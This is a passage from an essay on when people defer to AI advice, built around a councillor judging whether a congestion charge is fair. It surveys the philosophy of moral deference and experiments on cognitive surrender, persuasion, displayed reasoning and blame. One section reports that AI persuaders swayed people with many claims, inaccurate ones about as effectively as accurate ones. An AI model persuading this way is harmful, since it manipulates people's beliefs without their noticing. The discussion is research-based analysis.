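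- **Foundational deference:** the AI's verdict rests on a value she doesn't hold, such as that road space should go to whoever will pay most for it, and she adopts that value because the AI has it.

Howell sees no problem with empirical deference and finds foundational deference the most troubling. If the AI answers only "yes, it's fair", the councillor can't tell which kind of deference she is engaging in. She should at least ask which values the answer depends on.

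Hills objects to moral deference even when the adviser is right, because it gives people a true belief without the understanding they need for virtue and morally worthy action. Sarah McGrath also holds that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action, according to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*. On this view, a councillor who votes for a fair charge because the AI called it fair votes correctly but doesn't respond to what makes it fair. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", in contrast to someone who merely has access to one.

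The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is valuable and that testimony alone doesn't provide it, but points out that ignoring reliable advice doesn't either. If the councillor ignores the AI and gets the answer wrong, she has neither understanding nor a true belief. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* adds that deferring gives people true moral beliefs that can help them reach understanding later, and that deference seems to be a necessary part of moral education.

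People also take moral advice all the time. Sliwa (2012) argues that moral testimony is no different from any other kind. *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism* retells one of her examples, which is close to the council's question. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's less wealthy family has offered less than half of the cost. They wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's family for more, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. Few people would think less of them for seeking this advice. However, relying on the friend is easier to accept than relying on a one-word answer from an app, because the friend may know both families and they can ask the friend to explain.

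Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, makes the stronger claim that people are sometimes morally required to defer. He argues that, other things being equal, we must minimise the risk of doing wrong, which sometimes means following a moral expert. If the AI were more reliable about fairness than the councillor and she still insisted on her own judgement, other people would suffer from her extra mistakes so that she could think for herself.

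Minimising the risk can mean voting against the AI's answer, because some wrongs are worse than others. In the earlier example, the AI's answer left the councillor 59.5 per cent confident that the charge was fair. If imposing an unfair charge would be more than about one and a half times as bad as rejecting a fair one, she should vote against the charge.

Enoch accepts that moral deference seems fishy and traces this to the emotions that usually go with moral judgements. These emotions are directed at the particular things that are good or bad, not at goodness or badness in the abstract. A councillor who defers might vote against an unfair charge because she wants to avoid unfairness, without feeling anything about the care worker who waits an hour for a bus.

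The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Hills identifies something that people lose by deferring, while Enoch says what they should do when their own judgement is worse. Hills accepts that people probably sometimes have most reason to defer, and Howell says the loss may almost always matter less than the risk of acting wrongly. If the AI is better at judging fairness, the councillor should probably vote as it recommends and then try to work out why it is right. With forty items on the agenda, though, she may never get round to working that out.

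### What people do with an AI's reasons

If an AI gives its reasons, people can try to understand its answer, but they may not try. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the seller should do on a 100-point scale, read the AI's advice, and answered again.

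In the experiment that varied the reasons, 663 people read advice to choose the selfish option in a dilemma. One group read plausible reasons for it, another read only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away. Advice with plausible reasons was not significantly more persuasive than advice with no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it.

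Good reasons may still have an effect, despite this result. The groups given plausible reasons and no reasons together averaged a shift of 8.4 points, which implies about 10 points for plausible reasons if the groups were the same size. A difference of 3 points could easily be chance, but it could also be a small real effect. The advice came from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and people who had already thought about the laptop may not have found its reasons new.

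In another of the experiments, some of the 490 participants first saw the AI give useless advice, such as suggesting interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. They trusted the AI less than participants who had seen it give good advice, but its moral advice changed their answers just as much. This suggests that people in this experiment weren't deferring to the AI because of its record, although that record covered only a few exchanges.

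By contrast, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that, across 18 moral dilemmas, AI recommendations with reasoning influenced people about as much as human social pressure did, while unexplained recommendations had less influence. The paper interprets this as people integrating the AI's arguments into their own thinking, but longer, more fluent advice could also just look more authoritative. Asking people a changed version of the question afterwards, without the AI, would help separate the two explanations.

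### Whether there is anything to be reliable about

The argument for deferring depends on the question about the charge having a right answer. *Moral realists* think that moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so a person or an AI could be an expert on them. McGrath raised a puzzle for this view by asking why, if moral facts are like other facts, people are happy to defer about engines but not about right and wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that people are suspicious of moral deference because they are generally suspicious of deferring to a peer, meaning someone no better placed to judge than they are. If so, the suspicion should fade once an AI is clearly better at moral judgement than the person asking.

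It is hard to show that an AI's moral advice is better than a human's. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, studied how people perceive AI moral advice, and Landes and colleagues report that people rated it as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. Those ratings measure approval rather than accuracy. To score the AI's accuracy, someone would already need to know the right answers, and would then seem not to need the AI.

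Howell thinks this problem is less serious than it looks, because a person can judge some moral questions well, test an adviser on those, and defer on others. The councillor could ask the AI about a charge that applied only to people whose surnames began with M, or one that exempted councillors. If it called either fair, she would know not to trust it. But almost any competent system would pass such easy tests, so passing them is little evidence that it would judge well in a case on which reasonable people disagree.

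Howell also warns against using moral disagreement to dismiss the adviser. If disagreement shows that nobody can learn moral truths from testimony, it casts doubt on people's own moral intuitions too, so the councillor can't use it to discredit the AI while keeping full confidence in her own intuitions.

Other philosophers think value depends on a person's own attitudes, perhaps those they would have after careful reflection. If so, nobody can be an expert on what is fair regardless of what anyone cares about, but the AI could still know the councillor's attitudes better than she does. It might have read fifteen years of her speeches and noticed that she always sides with whoever has the fewest alternatives. On this view, her deference to the AI would most naturally be what Howell calls derivative, because the AI is working out what her own values imply.

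The question would then become partly checkable. The AI could write down what it predicts the councillor will think after she has spent a day on the estate and heard both sides, and someone could later compare the prediction with her view. If she read the prediction first, it might influence her, and the test would be worthless. Someone would also have to decide which kind of reflection counts, since she might reach one view after a day on the estate and another after a week with the town's accounts.

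If fairness depends on each person's attitudes, an AI that tells every councillor the charge is fair may be right for some and wrong for others. It should first ask whose values to use.

One of Howell's examples suggests that even a correct report of a person's values may not be enough. If he lost his memory and learned that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it again. But if he forgot his moral views and learned that he used to think abortion was wrong, adopting that belief on his former self's word would seem problematic. Similarly, an AI might correctly tell the councillor what she values, but she might still need to consider it before she could hold it as her own view.

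Some philosophers deny that moral claims are ever true. If they are right, the AI can't be reliable about fairness, though it can still be reliable about how the charge would affect people and how they would feel about it.

### What the councillor still has to settle

Even if the councillor accepts every answer, she still has to decide which questions to ask, which source to trust and what to do with the answers. An AI could take over much of this too.

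The council asked whether the charge was fair. It didn't ask whether higher parking fees would be fairer, or whether the charge could wait until the estate had a better bus service. An AI could suggest both questions, and probably others that no councillor would think of. It could also rank them, but that requires a view about what matters to the town. If the AI infers this from the council's past decisions, the council will keep asking about whatever it used to care about. Otherwise, the AI is setting the agenda. At the extreme, the council could instruct the AI once to tell it whatever it most needs to know, and never choose another question.

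Choosing a source is harder to hand over completely. If the councillor asks the AI whether she should trust it, she can rely on its answer only as far as she already trusts it. Asking a second AI doesn't solve the problem, because she then has to trust that one. Howell argues more generally that if people had to know a source was reliable before they could learn anything from it, they would need another source to tell them so, and so on without end.

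DuVall nevertheless argues that immediate, automatic trust in language models is unjustified on the main philosophical accounts of testimony. Once the councillor trusts one source, she can use it for much of the remaining checking, such as comparing the records of other systems. But she still has to choose that first source, and many people may just use whichever assistant came with their phone.

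Believing that the charge is fair also doesn't settle how she should vote, because she may have promised the estate to oppose it. Howell likewise separates belief from action, noting that he might wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about whether it looks good. An AI could weigh her promise against everything else and recommend a vote, so this choice stays with her for some reason other than an AI's inability to make it.

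It stays with her because the town's rules give her the vote, and because people want someone to answer for it. According to earlier research cited in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people want to ask questions, hear explanations and hold someone responsible after moral incidents. At a public meeting on the estate, the councillor could read out the AI's explanation. But if a resident asks about a night shift that the explanation doesn't mention, she will have to understand the reasons well enough to answer, or admit that she can't explain what she voted for.

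## Whether people accept or ignore AI answers

The town's rules leave the councillor free to ignore the AI, so if it replaces her own reasoning, that seems to be at least partly her choice. In some experiments on how people make this choice, they followed AI when it was wrong, and in others they disregarded it when it was right.

### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In an invented example, a kettle and a mug cost £22 together, and the kettle costs £20 more than the mug. The mug seems to cost £2, but it costs £1. Some participants had a ChatGPT window beside each puzzle, which they could use as much as they liked or not at all. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, at random, with a short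 explanation.

The three experiments had 1,372 participants in total, including a small extra online sample. In the first, 359 people came to a university laboratory. The 121 who worked without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those who had the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong.

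The last figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. If those who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as people without it, about 46 in 100 would have been right, and the results imply that only about 19 in 100 were right after wrong advice. The advice therefore led roughly 27 people in 100 to give a wrong answer when they would otherwise have given the right one, while another 54 would have been wrong without it. Shaw and Nave count everyone who followed wrong advice as a case of *cognitive surrender*, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But this includes someone who worked out £2 for herself and then found that the chatbot agreed.

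The effect on confidence is harder to explain away. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, against 65 per cent for people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't reliably less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to give right or wrong answers. If the councillor is like them, she can't count on feeling doubtful when an answer needs checking.

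### Time pressure, pay and feedback

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 per cent right when the chatbot was accurate, far more than people got alone with unlimited time. When it was wrong, they got 12.1 per cent right. The time limit didn't reliably change how well people told good advice from bad.

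In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether their answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the other participants. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2 per cent against 87.6 per cent), so they became better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

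Shaw and Nave always gave pay and feedback together, so it is unclear which of them helped. This matters to the council because it could reward councillors for considering carefully whether the charge is fair, but it has no way to tell them afterwards whether they were right.

Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were more likely to resist it. Intelligence seems to have mattered less for whether people used the chatbot. In the second experiment, people who used it often had almost the same test scores as people who hardly used it, but trusted AI considerably more. The link between trust and reliance may be specific to trust in AI, because *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies a general tendency to trust did not predict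 how much people relied on AI.

### Whether following the chatbot was a mistake

These were short puzzles that mislead most people who try them, and the AI was wrong by design. Participants had no warning of this, and may reasonably have assumed that ChatGPT was good at them. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said that the next question is when it is good to outsource one's thinking.

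The last column of the table gives a rough estimate, based on the puzzle results, of how often the chatbot would have to be right for people to do better with it than without it. The estimate assumes that people would keep using the chatbot and following its answers as they did in the experiments.

| Group | Right without chatbot | Right when chatbot was accurate | Right when chatbot was wrong | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
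|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People in the first experiment did slightly better with a chatbot even when it was wrong half the time, getting about 51 per cent right overall against 46 per cent without it. The paid group needed a more accurate chatbot to match their unaided score, mainly because that score was much higher.

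The same people could also look too sceptical. In the first experiment, they rejected 7.3 per cent of the chatbot's right answers and 20.2 per cent of its wrong ones. If they kept to those rates with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would get at most 89 per cent of answers right on the questions they asked it. They would get 95 per cent right by accepting every answer. So whether an experiment finds too much trust or too little depends partly on how accurate the researchers made the AI.

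### When people use AI too little

Research on people who ignore good automated advice is older than chatbots. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this *algorithm aversion*. In Shaw and Nave's summary, people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported *algorithm appreciation*, meaning that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's in structured tasks. The findings are compatible because people can prefer an algorithm until they see it fail.

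If visible mistakes are what put people off, the council could end up trusting its AI most on questions of fairness, where it has the least reason to. Sooner or later traffic counts will show that one of the AI's forecasts was wrong, and the councillors will remember it, but nothing will ever show them that a verdict on fairness was wrong.

Experts can also give too little weight to an AI they have no special reason to dislike. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. Seeing an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, although seeing contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated the AI's reading and their own as statistically independent.

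These mistakes can combine. Suppose an AI has used everything visible on a chest X-ray and puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of pneumonia. A radiologist reading the same image thinks the odds are 3 to 1 against. Because the AI has already used what she sees, she should settle on 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If she treats the two readings as independent and multiplies the odds, she arrives at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If she also discounts the AI's odds to 3 to 1, she ends up at even odds. If she had instead thought the odds were 3 to 1 in favour, the same two mistakes would have cancelled out and left her at 90 per cent. So the mistakes would do harm when she and the AI disagree, which is when the AI's help is most useful.

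Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, cases should go either to a human or to the AI, and only rarely to a human with AI assistance. For the town, this would mean letting the AI forecast traffic without an engineer adjusting the result, and leaving other questions entirely to people. Individuals would then hardly ever choose whether to accept or ignore an AI's answer, because whoever sorted the cases would have made that choice for them.

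### What separates the two patterns

Radiologists read images for a living and can form their own view before the AI's answer arrives, while many of the puzzle solvers probably had no answer, or only a hunch, when they opened the chat. The radiologists also received a prediction about an X-ray that they had to combine with their own view, which is hard to do well. The chatbot gave the puzzle solvers an answer with an explanation, which they could copy.

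Expertise also seems to matter on its own. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. Laypeople who saw an AI's explanations became more likely to follow it uncritically, while experienced doctors were less swayed by its wrong advice. But a doctor who gives little weight to any AI will also resist wrong advice, so researchers can tell good judgement from stubbornness only if they also measure how often people accept right advice, as Shaw and Nave did.

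Expertise does not always stop people from trusting an AI that is wrong. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which an AI's explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

If prior views are the main difference, the councillor will probably behave in both ways at the same meeting. She grew up on the estate and has a firm opinion about the charge, so she may give the AI's verdict less weight than it deserves. She hasn't thought about the thirty-first item, a drainage contract, so she may simply accept the AI's answer. The AI would then replace her own reasoning mostly on questions she hadn't begun to think about.

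### Persuasion by an AI that argues

The puzzle solvers could accept or ignore the chatbot's answer. People have less control over their beliefs if the AI is good at changing their minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people they tried to persuade. In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

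The debaters moved people 8.3 points further towards the policy than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still moved people 4.1 points less than AI did, and professional canvassers moved people 5.9 points less. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

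The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

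This weakens the hope that true claims are easier to argue for. Finnveden cited a 2024 test in which models seemed better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. The two results don't strictly conflict, because that test concerned whether the conclusion was true, while Hackenburg and colleagues examined the claims supporting a policy. But if people can't tell which supporting claims are false, they lose one of the usual ways to spot a bad argument.

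When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage to anyone's independence, though the council talks to its AI far more than once.

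The setting was also artificial in ways that probably helped the AI. The participants were online volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, which often lasted about a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues had also instructed the AI to persuade, and nobody gives an oracle that instruction. But they told it to persuade by providing information, which an oracle also does. If the council's AI explains its verdict on the charge in long messages full of facts, it will be doing much the same thing.

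Everyone in these experiments was free to disagree, but 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

### Showing the AI's reasoning

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing how an AI reached its answer helps people decide when to override it. In the study, 752 people played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave most weight to personality fit determined who should be hired, and participants could roughly infer the formula from ten past decisions.

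For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw only education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and Chen and colleagues told them that the AI could not see it. Participants decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned money for each right decision. One group saw the recommendation without reasoning, another saw it with brief reasoning and a third saw it with longer reasoning.

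When the AI knew as much as people did, their final decisions matched its recommendation 88.7 per cent of the time if it showed no reasoning and 90.7 per cent if it showed longer reasoning. When people also had important information about personality fit that the AI lacked, agreement fell to 77.3 per cent without reasoning, but only to 81.3 per cent with brief reasoning and 81.7 per cent with longer reasoning. This information improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group that saw no reasoning and by 15.0 points in the group that saw longer reasoning.

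So people did use what they knew, but used less of it when the AI appeared to have thought things through. The effect is small, about four decisions in 100. Landes and colleagues, who used moral dilemmas, couldn't reliably detect any extra persuasion from plausible reasons. Part of the difference in accuracy may also have arisen because the reasoning modestly improved people's decisions on the first 20 candidates, when the AI was worth following, which left them less room to improve on the next 20.

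Lack and colleagues suggest why displayed reasoning might have such an effect, though they ran no experiment of their own. They argue that step-by-step reasoning makes an AI seem able to think, and so makes it seem like something people could hand a decision to. In their view, this doesn't necessarily increase deference, because people defer when they also believe the AI knows better than they do. They add that the displayed steps may not match how the AI reached its answer, and they recommend discouraging product designs that show users such reasons.

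That recommendation goes too far for the council. Each candidate in Chen and colleagues' task had just three ratings, which left little to understand, so the task could hardly show what people lose when they don't see the AI's reasons. If the councillor sees only "fair", she can't notice that the AI has overlooked the night shift on the estate or that it counts an hour's wait for a bus as a minor inconvenience. The AI's reasons may impress her somewhat too much, but she needs them to correct it.

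### Interfaces that keep people reasoning

Designers have tried to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called such devices *cognitive forcing functions* and found that they can reduce over-reliance on AI. They take more effort, however, and Lack and colleagues note that people tend to prefer designs that require no more than a glance at the AI's work.

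Gajos and Mamykina (2022) compared several ways of presenting AI help with nutrition decisions. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better choices but learned nothing, and the same was true of people who answered first and then saw the AI's advice. People who saw only the explanation and had to decide for themselves made better choices and also learned.

Chen and colleagues' experiment also suggests that answering before seeing the AI's answer protects people only partly. All of the participants did this, and the AI's displayed reasoning still drew them towards its answer. With no comparison group that skipped this step, the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without it.

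The time needed would be a serious obstacle for the council. If a councillor took ten minutes to form a view on each of forty items, she would need almost seven hours before she looked at any of the AI's answers. Accuracy may also suffer, because someone who has committed herself to an answer may be slower to give it up, even when the AI is more reliable. But the council would have fifteen opinions that the AI hadn't influenced, which it could combine with the AI's answer. It could get most of that benefit in much less time by asking for independent answers only on the few items that matter most.

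Hackenburg and colleagues in effect tested another design when they limited the speed and length of the AI's replies. The limits reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. But each reply took about a minute and a half, or nearly ten minutes of waiting in a typical conversation. People also rated the AI's arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Few people would choose this design over a faster one.

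Giving people information without a recommendation looks like the best design for the question about the charge. The AI would tell the councillor what a care worker would pay each week, how many households on the estate own a car and what other towns have done, and she would judge the fairness herself. Howell calls this empirical deference and finds it unobjectionable. But the AI still selects the facts, and in the persuasion experiments, AI changed people's minds by supplying a large number of facts. If the councillor reached her verdict from forty facts that all supported it, she would have done her own reasoning, but the AI could have predicted the result.

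### Consulting, accepting and checking

"Accepting or ignoring" an AI covers three choices: whether to ask it, whether to believe its answer, and whether to check that answer first.

People in Shaw and Nave's experiments chose whether to consult the chatbot. They had to open a window and type a question, which they did on about half the puzzles. Those who trusted AI did it more often. Outside the laboratory, this choice is disappearing. Google, for instance, puts an AI summary at the top of many search results without asking users if they want one. The councillor could decide never to consult the AI about the charge and still read its answer in a colleague's briefing note.

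It is much less clear that people decide to accept an answer. Pay and feedback together doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, so they do have some control. Absurd reasons also put people off in Landes and colleagues' moral dilemmas, which suggests some screening. But the experiments record people's answers and not their thoughts, so we can't tell whether someone considered the AI's answer and decided to trust it or accepted it without thinking.

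Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* that a belief can depend on an AI's output even when the person feels they reached it independently. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. He keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see himself as a Waitrose shopper without ever deciding to, although his own values might have led him to a cheaper shop.

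Judging by people's behaviour, checking an AI answer seems to be their least common response to it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied real chatbot conversations and found 368,644 user replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of these replies. But among conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, the most sceptical tenth had a rate above 70 per cent. Very sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing, perhaps because a user quickly finds out that a technical answer is wrong when the fix fails.

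The 28.7 per cent figure could be too high or too low. The records don't show whether people looked something up elsewhere, so some who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it carefully. But asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the reply comes from the same source as the original claim. The chatbots also made independent checking difficult, as only 1.33 per cent of their answers contained a web address. Nearly a third seemed to refer to research, reports or experts, though the method for detecting this overcounts.

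People don't always follow the links that AI answers give to their sources. Lack and colleagues cite a study of Google's AI summaries in which fewer than 1 per cent of searchers clicked through to check the source. Many of those searches were presumably about trivial matters not worth checking, so the figure is weak evidence of what people do when more is at stake.

People therefore choose to check AI answers mostly when they have a reason to doubt them and an easy way to test them. The councillor has both for a traffic forecast. If she asks whether the charge is fair, she could look up the facts the AI relied on, but to check its verdict she would have to work through the question herself, and she may have turned to the AI to avoid that work.

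## Social costs of ignoring AI, and the choice of which AI to trust

People who ignored the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments risked only a wrong answer to a puzzle. The councillor's decisions are public, so she also risks blame. If she votes against a drainage contract that the AI recommended and a street floods, residents will ask why she thought she knew better. She can answer that anyone would have done the same if the street floods after she follows the AI. She is free to ignore the AI, but she could face much more blame for a bad outcome if she does.

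### How public advice changes who gets blamed

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman uses the COVID-19 pandemic, which he says did more than $10 trillion of damage, to illustrate how trusting AI advice could prevent social harm. He thinks officials tend to do whatever is least likely to get them blamed. Local officials in Wuhan, for example, may have held back news of the first cases to avoid a panic that could hurt their careers. If their superiors had trusted an honest AI, the officials could have followed its advice to report the outbreak, and the advice would have protected them from blame.

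His other main example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before trials had finished. A politician who buys a vaccine that doesn't work will be embarrassed, but voters rarely blame one who spends too little and lets the pandemic last a few months longer. Shulman thinks it was worth spending at least ten times as much. If a public "HonestGPT" had recommended the higher spending, politicians could have cited its advice when a vaccine failed. Those who rejected that advice would "look much worse to the voters" when things went wrong.

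Suppose an official cares only about blame and has to answer a yes-or-no question. Failing after she rejects the AI's advice brings her *r* times as much blame as failing after she follows it. If she thinks the AI has a chance *q* of being wrong, she can expect *q* units of blame for following it and *r*(1 − *q*) for rejecting it. Rejecting it is better for her only when

*q* > *r* / (1 + *r*).

If *r* is 1, she rejects the advice whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If *r* is 3, she needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that it is wrong, so she will follow advice even when she is 70 per cent sure it is wrong. She still believes the AI is wrong, so she hasn't deferred, but her colleagues see only another vote for the AI's answer and may take it as a sign that she agrees.

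### Who gains and loses discretion

Shulman thinks top leaders would gain the most from AI. A president who wanted vaccines quickly couldn't understand all the technology or put trusted experts in every office, but an AI could tell him which official or regulation was causing a delay. Agencies would then find it harder to resist him. Shulman's example is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which stopped others from testing for COVID-19 while mistakes delayed its own test.

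Local officials would be protected but have less room for judgement. In Shulman's example, the AI advises them based on the whole country's objectives, so an official who thought her town's interests were different would find it harder to act on that view. Voters would gain a way to judge politicians. Shulman thinks the political effect could be enormous if even 5 per cent of voters took it seriously and voted accordingly.

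Pressure to follow AI would have reduced officials' discretion during the pandemic. Much of what they lost would have been the freedom to make serious mistakes, which is a strong argument for that pressure. But the same pressure applies to an official who is right when the AI is wrong.

Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that many people wouldn't trust an AI however good its record was. Shulman replies that leaders who have an AI they trust can change their own behaviour without convincing everyone else. This explains how advice could influence a president, but the advice could protect him from voters only if they trusted the AI too.

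### Mock jurors and doctors who reject AI advice

The best evidence on blame comes from medicine, where researchers have asked people to imagine they are jurors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) analysed answers from 1,356 US adults, who each read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with the help of an AI. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times larger, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

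Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the larger one. Doctors who gave the larger dose scored 5.09 if the AI had recommended it and 3.87 if it had recommended the standard one. Following the AI therefore added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose added 0.68. The people scoring the doctors cared more about whether a doctor had followed the AI than about whether she had followed normal medical practice.

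Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts instead of juries. The table separates the two effects using the average ratings from both studies.

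| Who judged the doctor | Points gained by following the AI | Points gained by giving the standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| US adults, 2023 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Following the AI helped in every group, though only slightly among German adults. For German doctors, the gain from giving the standard dose could easily be due to chance. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as AI use became more common, but in the later US sample the incentive was only about a third as large. The two studies recruited people differently, so the fall may not be real, but there is no sign of the predicted increase.

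Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study published that year in *NEJM AI*. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two cases in which a radiologist missed something, one a brain bleed and the other a chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the radiologist had no AI, that the AI had also missed the problem, or that the AI had found it. Some were also told how often the AI made mistakes.

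In the brain bleed case, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient when there was no AI. The share rose to 72.9 per cent when the AI had found the bleed, and fell to 50.0 per cent when the AI had missed it too. The fall was too small to rule out chance, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025). In the lung cancer case, more people also sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality: 78.7 per cent, against 64 or 65 per cent when there was no AI or when the AI had missed it too.

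These results support only half of Shulman's account. Jurors punished radiologists for contradicting an AI that was right, but agreeing with an AI that was wrong gave radiologists little or no protection. Half of the jurors still sided against a radiologist whose AI had made the same mistake. Agreeing with the AI protected radiologists only when jurors also learned how often its all-clears were wrong, which reduced the share siding with the patient to 34.0 per cent. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect" until they are told otherwise.

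If we treat the two percentages as amounts of blame, *r* is about 1.5 in the brain bleed case (72.9 divided by 50.0). A radiologist who worried only about lawsuits would then reject the AI's answer if she was more than about 59 per cent sure it was wrong. This figure is rough because it assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally likely to lead to a lawsuit. When an AI reports a bleed that isn't there, a radiologist who agrees with it may cause only an unnecessary second scan, so she has even more reason to agree.

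Radiologists can reduce the penalty by showing that they thought for themselves. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) describes a later study in which 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found her at fault if she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with about 53 per cent if she had also read it beforehand. But reading every scan twice takes time, and saving time is much of AI's appeal.

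### Judges who follow an algorithm

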